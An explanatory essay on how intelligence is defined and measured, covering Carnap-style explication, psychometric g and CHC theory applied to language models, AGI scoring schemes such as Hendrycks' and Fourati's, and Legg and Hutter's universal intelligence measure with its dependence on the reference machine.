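# What intelligence is, and what its final form would be in machines and in humans

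## What is in dispute when people define intelligence?

Intelligence, in ordinary use, is the ability to learn, reason, solve problems and cope with unfamiliar situations. People apply the word primarily to each other, but also to animals and, since the middle of the twentieth century, to machines. Psychologists have built tests for intelligence, computer scientists have tried to reproduce it, and philosophers have argued over what kind of thing it is, but no definition has become standard. The lack of one was tolerable when most comparisons were between schoolchildren, but it is less so when people ask whether a computer program is more intelligent than its users, or how far intelligence could grow before it reached a final form.

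Which things count as intelligent depends on the definition, and *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) brings together some seventy. Four examples show how the definitions differ: a pocket calculator, a crow that gets a piece of meat out of a kind of box it has never seen, a physicist, and a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer, reason and act). The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's definition, "the ability to solve hard problems", includes the physicist and the chatbot. It arguably includes the calculator too, since long division is hard for most people, though Minsky's phrase doesn't specify who must find the problems hard. The psychologist Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" probably excludes the crow. Another psychologist, Walter Dearborn,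 proposed "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", which includes the crow but excludes the calculator, because doing sums doesn't change it. The chatbot is harder to classify under Dearborn's definition, because its network usually stays fixed once training has ended, but it can use whatever a user tells it during a conversation. If intelligence is what lets an individual "adapt and thrive in any given environment", as the psychologist Dean Simonton has it, the crow may rank above the physicist in some environments, such as a forest in winter.

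Nobody learned anything new about the crow in the process. People disagree partly about which of several real properties should be called intelligence. They also disagree about facts, but this becomes clear only when the terms are precise enough. For example, researchers can find out how much a chatbot can profit by experience.

### What a definition is for

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, distinguishes two kinds of definition by their purpose. Dictionary definitions describe how people already use a word, while working definitions prescribe how a researcher will use it. A survey of speakers can show that a dictionary definition is wrong but can't refute a working definition, because a working definition is a proposal, and new theories often use old words in new ways.

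A definition may also have to support a measure, meaning a procedure that assigns scores. IQ is a measure with no agreed definition behind it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that modern IQ scores follow a bell curve with its mean set at 100, so a score always gives someone's standing relative to a larger group. It does not identify what the person has more or less of. A good definition, in turn, may not yield a number. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) notes that a property can allow comparisons without allowing measurement, either because it has no natural unit or because the ordering is partial, meaning that some pairs cannot be ranked. The crow and the chatbot may be such a pair.

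If no survey can refute a working definition, what makes one better than another? Wang borrows his answer from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced the same trouble with the word "probability" in 1950. Carnap called his method explication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap explains it, one replaces a somewhat unclear concept with a more exact one and judges the replacement by four tests, each a matter of degree:

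- Likeness to ordinary use. The new concept should preserve the intended uses of the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable departures. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish, against common usage, because a concept that left whales out served their research better.
- Exactness. The rules for using the concept should be clear enough to tie it to other exact concepts.
- Fruitfulness. The concept should help people to state general laws or prove theorems.
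- Simplicity. Among candidates that do equally well on everything else, take the simplest.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses an example to show why the first test is necessary. If we defined intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, the definition would be exact, simple and easy to apply with a stopwatch, but it would measure running speed rather than intelligence.

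Wang applies the tests to AI and rejects any definition of intelligence that an average human being fails to satisfy. A definition that only a human could satisfy also fails, because people talk meaningfully about animal and extraterrestrial intelligence. So does a definition that everything satisfies, and Wang observes that most people don't call ordinary programs intelligent for sorting lists or doing arithmetic. Definitions based on "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" fail the test of exactness unless those terms are defined first, which is no easier. For someone who wants to build an AI, a definition is fruitful if it shows which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to ignore.

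Wang then sorts the field's working definitions by how a machine is supposed to resemble a human: in brain structure, outward behaviour, the problems it can solve, particular functions such as planning or perception, or the general principle that leads from a lifetime's experience to action. Wang thinks progress toward one of these goals need not be progress toward another, although many researchers believe all five lead to the same result. Even a faithful simulation of a brain would not by itself produce human behaviour, which also depends on a human body and a human past. His own definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", is of the last kind, a general principle.

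The four tests do not by themselves settle which definition is best, because they can conflict, and Wang concedes that researchers weight them subjectively. Even people who accept the same test can disagree about how to apply it. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), replying to Wang in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that success at tasks should count for somewhat more than he allows, because that is closer to how we speak about animals and human experts. Both sides appeal to ordinary usage but disagree about which part of it matters.

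The philosopher Peter Strawson made a more basic objection, also recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that replacing an unclear concept with a clear one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and that they should disappear. For intelligence, each seems partly right. A researcher who defines a technical quantity and reports results about it has done nothing wrong. The problem arises when people cite those results as showing that a machine is, or is not, "intelligent", and readers take the word in its ordinary sense.

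According to Chen, the rival camps in the dispute over probability also had two different things in mind, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event. Carnap held that no broader concept covered both, which ought to worry anyone who hopes for one definition of intelligence. Chen wants intelligence to be a single concept, so that "more intelligent" means the same thing whether we compare two people or two AI systems. But nothing guarantees that it is, and Wang's five diverging approaches are some evidence that the word already has more than one meaning.

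### A century of attempts

Psychologists began testing intelligence before they agreed on what it was. Alfred Binet's 1905 test gave French children thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights. Terman adapted it for Americans, and the US Army built on that work to classify recruits. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium in which leading psychologists said what they took intelligence to be. Terman's and Dearborn's phrases come from that symposium. The answers differed in more than wording. Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". M. E. Haggerty gave a list that ran from sensation and perception to judgement and reasoning. L. L. Thurstone began with the capacity to hold back an instinctive response and try out alternatives in imagination first.

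Two years later, in a magazine article titled "Intelligence as the tests test it", the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed to settle the disagreement by defining intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. The definition has more merit than people allow when they quote it, as they often do, as a joke or an admission of defeat. Legg and Hutter stress that standard tests give stable results, agree with one another fairly well, and predict success at school. A science can make a lot of progress with a reliable measure before it understands what is being measured. But Boring's definition doesn't help someone writing a new test decide whether it is an intelligence test. It also assumes that everyone who takes the test is human. Remembering digits and doing sums were once considered hallmarks of intelligence and still appear in some tests, but they are trivial for a machine.

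Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence to look for agreement among them. They took eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from AI researchers, and found three common features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." They also turned this definition into a mathematical formula.

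The definitions agree less than this suggests. Goals or ends appear in ten of the eighteen definitions by AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own, but in none of the eighteen from dictionaries and professional bodies, where learning and understanding dominate. Legg and Hutter answer that their definition implicitly includes learning and understanding, because an agent needs them to succeed across many environments. That may be so, but it makes learning a means to intelligence, while Woodrow considered learning to be intelligence itself and would have had no reason to give up that view. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

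### Neighbours of intelligence

Some of the confusion comes from properties that usually accompany intelligence in people but need not do so elsewhere, the most closely related being knowledge. In 1921, V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", but an encyclopedia contains more knowledge than a physicist without being intelligent. Psychologists have tried to test the capacity separately, for instance with John Raven's progressive matrices, where the test-taker works out how a series of simple shapes continues and needs almost no prior knowledge. The distinction matters especially for chatbots, because their training text is so vast that an impressive answer may be mostly recall.

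A creature is conscious if it has experiences, meaning that it feels like something to be that creature. Hardly any of the definitions in the collection require consciousness. The psychologist James Drever's comes closest, requiring that an individual be "aware, however dimly" of how its behaviour bears on an objective. One can still hold that real understanding is impossible without experience, but that is a substantial claim, and building it into the definition would hide the need to argue for it.

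People disagree about whether intelligence includes rationality, which is believing and acting as one's evidence and aims warrant. Wang notes a tradition in AI research, in which he places Herbert Simon, Stuart Russell, Hutter and himself, that treats intelligence as a form of rationality, making the best possible decision in the light of experience. On that usage, gambling away her salary would count against a physicist's intelligence, though in everyday speech she can do so and still be brilliant.

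People also disagree about whether more power or resources make something more intelligent, and this dispute matters most for machines. Advertisers call a product intelligent when they mean that it is better or more powerful. Wang sets this usage aside, but the link between power and intelligence is harder to dismiss when someone moves a program, unchanged, to a computer ten times as fast. The program becomes more intelligent if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, some of which have deadlines, but not if it is, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil put it, the ability "to use optimally limited resources". The dispute also arises in chess, which machines came to play well largely by brute-force search. People are reluctant to call trying every possibility intelligent, even when it works perfectly.

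The same difficulty arises with tools. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and actions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), compares crediting the model with what the harness adds to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when she picks up a calculator. The paper still recommends testing the whole system, because the parts are hard to separate and nobody will use the model alone. That is sensible for finding out what a product can do, but it makes the definition of intelligence depend on what one counts as part of the system.

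### AGI, superintelligence and "final form"

People coined the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to distinguish broad competence from programs that do one thing well. Mark Gubrud used it first, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about how new technologies might set off arms races. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could take over essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the phrase again when Ben Goertzel was looking for a book title. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001; Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as 2002 or so. Goertzel thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He also rejected "strong AI", partly because it implied that everyone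 else's systems were weak and partly because the philosopher John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether machines really have minds.

Goertzel was not very fond of the chosen phrase, "artificial general intelligence," either. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means. By the book's own account, AGI requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve a variety of problems, including new ones that the system did not know about when its makers created it. Gubrud's standard compares a system with human workers, while the book's is based on learning and makes no reference to humans. A system could meet either standard without meeting the other, so two people can disagree about whether AGI exists while agreeing on everything the system does. Some computer scientists hold that large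 language models have already achieved AGI, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports, and others dispute what the term describes.

Superintelligence, a term made familiar by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name, means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Wang argues that whether the idea makes sense depends on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is a set of solvable problems, machines will very likely overtake us, since the set they can solve keeps growing and ours stays roughly the same. If it is a set of principles, a machine that follows them may be more powerful than we are at some things, but we already understand the principles it runs on, and there is no higher kind of intelligence for it to have. This argument from principles is weaker than it looks.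 Someone who knows the rules of chess, and even how a chess program searches, still cannot foresee its moves or beat it. Bostrom's definition also concerns performance, so the argument does not rule out superintelligence in that sense. It does cast doubt on the idea of an endless series of levels of intelligence above the human one.

The "final form" of intelligence can mean three things. It can mean the greatest possible degree of intelligence, if there is one, as there is a greatest possible speed. This sense requires a definition that at least ranks minds by intelligence, and if the definition leaves some pairs of minds unranked, there may be several minds that no other surpasses and no single best one. It can also mean the point where growth ends. Water, wind and weight stop an oak from growing before it reaches the greatest height a tree could have, and a growing intelligence might likewise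 stop because it lacked energy or saw no use in going on. Finally, it can mean an ideal, a mind with nothing left to correct. That ideal depends on what one thinks a mind ought to be, so a person could hold that a perfected human mind would be wiser than ours but no faster.

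## Can machines be measured by the abilities that human tests measure?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes in their head and remembering strings of digits. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The pattern gave psychologists a reason to speak of general intelligence as well as separate talents. Some researchers now look for it in AI systems, and others score the systems on a list of abilities taken from human testing.

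### From correlations to a general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, accounts for the correlations between scores on different tests. In his model, each score depends partly on g and partly on something specific to that test, and the specific parts are unrelated to each other. A test's correlation with g is called its loading, and the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

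Take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and shape rotation. Vocabulary correlates at 0.56 with arithmetic and at 0.48 with rotation, while arithmetic correlates at 0.42 with rotation. With v, a and r for the three loadings, that gives v × a = 0.56, v × r = 0.48 and a × r = 0.42. Multiply the first two equations and divide by the third, and a and r cancel:

v² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

So v = 0.8, which gives a = 0.7 and r = 0.6. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the spread in people's scores) that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%. Their average is about 50%, at the top of the 40 to 50% range that Ilić and Gignac give as typical for humans.

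This example can't show that Spearman was right, because three loadings can be found to fit nearly any three correlations. The model can be tested only with four or more tests. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so a reading test with a loading of 0.5 should correlate at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the others. If reading and vocabulary correlate at 0.60 instead, they share something beyond g, and the analyst adds a narrower "group factor" for verbal ability. Factor analysis does this for dozens of tests at once and measures how far the best solution's predictions are from the observed correlations.

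### What g might be

Spearman suspected a single cause, which he pictured as a kind of mental energy. But other arrangements produce the same numbers.

Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that abilities can become correlated by helping each other grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading teaches new words. In their simulations, the abilities start out unrelated, but after enough growth, simulated people who are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest, even though the model includes no general ability.

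Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016 that different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. In an older and simpler version of the idea, from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, a test score is the sum of many unrelated and equally important processes. If each of our three tests draws on 100 processes, and vocabulary and arithmetic share 56 of them, those two tests correlate at 0.56. Overlaps of 48 and 42 produce the other two correlations. Factor analysis would then produce a general factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, even if as few as four processes were common to all three tests. Kovacs and Conway add that the processes controlling attention and working memory are used in most tests and act as bottlenecks, so a person who is weak in them fails many kinds of problem however good their other processes are. On this account, g summarises people's scores roughly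 as a price index summarises prices, and does not correspond to any single thing in the head.

All three accounts explain differences between people, which is easy to forget when discussing machines. If everyone had equally good memories, memory would contribute nothing to g, even though everyone would need memory to complete a test.

### CHC theory and an "AGI Score"

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, or CHC theory, organises what psychologists have found since Spearman. Raymond Cattell separated fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from the knowledge they have built up. His student John Horn added more abilities. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and in 1993 arranged the results in three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities (such as memory span) at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones (such as visual processing) above them, and g at the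 top. Horn never accepted the top layer. Current versions have about sixteen broad abilities, and most major IQ tests now follow the model in some way.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns CHC theory into a scoring scheme for AI. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divides these abilities into ten domains worth ten points each. Anyone can pose the tasks and judge the answers by hand. The scheme excludes physical skills and economic usefulness by design. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, scored as follows.

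| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

This profile is far more uneven than a healthy adult's would be. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a domain whose sample tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how engineers work around such gaps, for example by feeding a model a history of documents because it can't remember them from last week. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality.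 Whether they are right to mark the model down depends on the question about harnesses in the previous section, because a system that keeps notes in a file and consults them may be able to recall the address even though its network has learned nothing.

The total is not an estimate of g, because it wasn't extracted from correlations between tests. It weights the domains equally, and Hendrycks and colleagues say others could reasonably choose different weights. The total also depends on how the domains are counted. Ilić and Gignac found that knowledge tests and reading tests form a single group factor in language models, and they cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two abilities correlated at 0.91. If general knowledge were merged with reading and writing into one domain, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 53%. A score of 57% also doesn't mean that GPT-5 has 57% of an ordinary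 adult's ability, since full marks require mastery of everything on the list, from calculus to musical judgement, which most people with a college degree don't have.

The scores are also getting old. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score of GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, so it doesn't show how far current models are from AGI.

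### What a zero should cost

A sum allows strength in one domain to make up for total failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that minds and machines don't work this way, because reasoning depends on memory and a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. He recalculates the score with a family of averages, each of which raises the domain scores to a power p, takes their ordinary average, and then raises the result to the power 1/p. Lowering p makes the weakest domain matter more. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of their scores, and when p is −1, it is the harmonic mean.

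Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table. The score falls to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0, and zero at p = −0.5 and p = −1. His proposed measure averages the score over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The true geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores is zero, because a single zero makes their product zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a floor of a millionth of full marks, which gives 16%. A floor a thousand times smaller would halve that figure, and a floor of 1% would raise it to nearly 40%, with no change in GPT-5's abilities. The 24% is somewhat arbitrary for the same reason. Fourati also tries raising memory storage from zero to 30% while leaving the other scores alone. The ordinary average rises by three points, but by the same formula the geometric mean jumps from 16% to about 55%. Gaining some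 memory storage may transform a system that much, but the formula assumes this, so the jump isn't evidence for it.

Fourati supports the stricter score, 24%, by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on different tests to match, and by the same reasoning a harder set of puzzles would have supported an even stricter average.

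After brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events. William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported four years later that his IQ was 112, which is above average. Someone with full marks in nine of the domains and a complete loss of memory storage would score 90% on the ordinary average and 25% on Fourati's geometric mean with its floor. If intelligence is the ability to solve the problem in front of you, 25% is far too low. But Molaison needed other people's care for the rest of his life, and if intelligence is what lets someone manage over weeks and years, 90% looks too high. These are different definitions of intelligence, and choosing an averaging formula doesn't settle which one is right. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of Fourati's point. They say "amnesia" would severely limit an AI with a 90% total and no memory storage,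 and they recommend reporting the profile along with the total.

### A profile in place of a total

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 gives no total score. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which each require several of the basic ones. The list overlaps only partly with the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. It has no separate entry for mathematics or for reading and writing, and it leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware and the network connection. GPT-5 lost seven points for speed in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme.

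In the evaluation, researchers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each of ten faculties. The tasks should be unpublished, so that the answers can't be in the training data, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education does the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. Finally, the researchers report the system's percentile in the human distribution for each faculty, along with the uncertainty.

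Comparing a system with a sample of people is better than comparing it with an imagined well-educated adult, but the resulting profile is harder to interpret than it seems. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately. The share of people it matches on all ten at once depends on how strongly the faculties correlate, so the positive manifold matters here too. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only about one person in eleven falls below the median on everything. A system exactly at the median in every faculty would outscore only that one person in eleven on all ten. Likewise, only about one person in eleven is above the median on everything. As a definition of general intelligence, "above the median in all ten" would therefore fail Wang's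 requirement that an average human being satisfy it. Burnell and colleagues don't offer it as a definition, but others could easily use it as one.

The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper are of hypothetical systems, because half the abilities on its list lacked good tests. At the launch, they announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with results due on 1 June 2026.

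### One factor in machines too?

Both schemes take their list of abilities from humans. Another approach is to collect the scores of many AI models and see which abilities correlate. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 language models from the public repository Hugging Face, discarded near-copies until 591 were left, and compared their results on twelve tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with both figures well above those for humans.

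Some of the difference comes from the tests. Many had hundreds or thousands of questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring. Longer tests give more reliable scores, and more reliable scores correlate more strongly with each other. None of the twelve tests was spatial. These reasons don't explain all of the difference, because the average correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63, while the verbal parts of the standard Wechsler intelligence tests correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

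Later analyses also find a large first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI) and attributes 75% of the variance to one factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component accounts for 90% across five benchmarks, but with only 19 models. In its slightly wider set of six benchmarks, a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge are nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. An earlier study led by Ryan Burnell, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found an average correlation of 0.56 and settled on three factors. The positive manifold therefore appears across samples, but the number of factors depends on which models and tests are included.

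The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that models have one underlying capability, so its scores are not further evidence that they do. It would give each model a single number even if two would describe the models better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes this assumption to put models that took different benchmarks on a common scale, which sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score on that scale rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

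I think most psychologists would say we can learn less from a general factor among models than from one among people, if they looked at the composition of the sample.

 

The 591 models ranged from about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to well over 80 billion, and parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Testing them together is a little like testing four-year-olds alongside adults. Vocabulary would correlate with arithmetic, and even with shoe size, because all three increase with age. Similarly, bigger models with more training do better at nearly everything, which could produce a large general factor without any shared mechanism for reasoning.

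Factor analysis also can't detect that every model lacks an ability, because it uses only differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If all models did, a single factor could still explain nearly all the variance in their scores, even though none of them had lasting memory.

### Does the same test measure the same thing?

The questions on an IQ test matter mainly as indicators of intelligence. Vocabulary, for example, is a good indicator because people with roughly similar exposure to a language differ in how much they learn from it. A language model is trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, so we can't infer its intelligence from its vocabulary in the same way. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure.

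Failures can mislead as well. GPT-4 got no marks for the simplest reading and writing tasks, such as naming the letter missing from "do_r", but full marks for writing clear prose. That combination would be bizarre in a person, and in a child the wrong answers would point to illiteracy. In GPT-4 they point to a quirk of the input format, because language models receive text in chunks that are often whole words and so have trouble with individual letters.

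Ilić and Gignac assigned their tests to four broad CHC abilities according to what the tests seem to require, and predicted that the scores would group accordingly. The factor model based on that prediction didn't produce an interpretable solution. One test they had classed as fluid reasoning, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, correlated at only 0.45 with another fluid reasoning test, made up of elementary mathematics problems, but at 0.95 with a reading test in which the model picks the right word to complete a sentence. Labels based on what a task demands of people did not predict how the models' scores would group. This doesn't refute CHC theory for machines, since the tests were poor measures of fluid reasoning, as Ilić and Gignac acknowledge. But it does mean that a benchmark's description isn't enough to establish that it measures fluid reasoning in machines.

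In *Defining intelligence* (2024), Gignac and Szodorai define artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to complete novel tasks, and distinguish it from achievement, which is skill gained by training on the kind of task in question. A student who has worked through every past paper may get the same mark as one who has never seen such questions, but only the second student's mark is good evidence of intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai conclude that the evidence on current systems favours "artificial achievement and expertise". Ilić and Gignac therefore call their factor "artificial general ability", which leaves open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Szodorai would also use "AGI" to mean the positive manifold itself, so a population of weak models could show AGI as long as their scores on different tests rose and fell together.

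That conclusion dates from 2024 and needs checking against newer models, but the distinction doesn't depend on the date. Held-out tasks address only part of the problem. A model can't have memorised answers that nobody has published, but a new question can still be of a very familiar type. How familiar it is depends on the training data, which companies rarely disclose.

Burnell and colleagues' framework concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so, which partly answers the objection. This answer works when we want to know about the task itself. If a system can't recall this morning's conversation, it lacks that ability, whatever its memory is made of. The answer works less well for a vocabulary test or a puzzle with shapes, which matter only as signs of something else.

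Psychologists have a standard check, called measurement invariance, for whether a test measures the same ability in two groups of people. If it does, people with equal ability should have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. The human samples that Burnell and colleagues propose would allow a version of this check for machines. Researchers could match people and models on overall reasoning score and then see whether the same questions are hard for both. If the models failed questions that nearly all the matched people got right, and passed ones that most of those people failed, an equal score would not mean an equal ability to reason.

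## Can intelligence be defined for any possible agent?

Intelligence tests designed for people assume a lot about the test-taker, such as the ability to see and use language. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that assumes almost nothing, so that a person, a crow and a program not yet written could all be compared on one scale. They started from their informal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part of it mathematically.

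### Building the formula

An agent, written π, is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened to it so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to those actions. The two take turns, and on each of its turns the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. How the agent chooses doesn't matter, so π could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

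Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, and before they land the agent guesses how many heads there will be. If the guess is right, the agent keeps the coins. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps track of the results will learn to guess something else.

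The reward takes the place of a goal. People can't explain a goal to a dog in words, but they can train it with treats, and the same method works on any agent that can register a number. The environment determines what the agent must do to earn the reward, so setting a new task only requires building a new environment.

Turning a stream of rewards into a score requires deciding how early rewards compare with late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 points and the second 36, but after 1,000 turns the second is ahead. Legg and Hutter let the environment determine how much timing matters. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so an environment that favours haste gives its rewards early. The agent's value in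 an environment, V, is its expected total reward there, averaged over chance outcomes.

Legg and Hutter define the "wide range of environments" as the set E of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an IQ test, the series 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then gives 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. If intelligent agents prefer simple explanations, a measure of intelligence should reward that preference, at least on average.

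To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no short program. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each additional bit of complexity halves it. A complex environment can still be easy, since an intricate world might give full reward whatever the agent does.

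Putting the pieces together gives the agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E.

An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all the environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment among many. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, an uncomputable agent that Hutter had already defined, scores highest. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank.

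### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist gets full reward in A and none in B or C. A generalist does fairly well in A and very well in B and C.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.9 |
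| C | 10 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.125** | **0.104** |

The specialist wins because its one speciality happens to be the simplest environment. But another reference machine might have a shorter program for B than for A. If we swap the complexities of A and B, the specialist's score drops to about 0.031 and the generalist's rises to about 0.132, even though neither agent has changed.

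The choice of machine can greatly change the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with an interpreter program, so switching machines changes a complexity by at most the interpreter's length. That is usually reassuring, because a few hundred bits hardly matter for a string with a complexity of a billion bits, but the formula uses complexity as an exponent. A difference of two bits changes a weight by a factor of four, which was enough to reverse the order above, and a difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰. The simplest environments carry the most weight, and a few bits make the most difference for them.

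### How much depends on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the theory doesn't guarantee this. For any agent, there is an environment that never gives a reward to agents that start with the same action as that agent, and gives full reward to all others. Some reference machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight. On that machine, the chosen agent scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

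Even AIXI can score close to the minimum if the examiner's reference machine differs from its own. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective", even though Hutter co-wrote the original definition.

In pure prediction, experience corrects a bad starting point, because a predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed right. But an agent learns only about what it tries. If an agent's reference machine makes it nearly certain that leaving its routine means zero reward forever, and the routine yields reasonably high reward, the agent will never leave and never discover the mistake. Leike and Hutter call such a starting belief a dogmatic prior.

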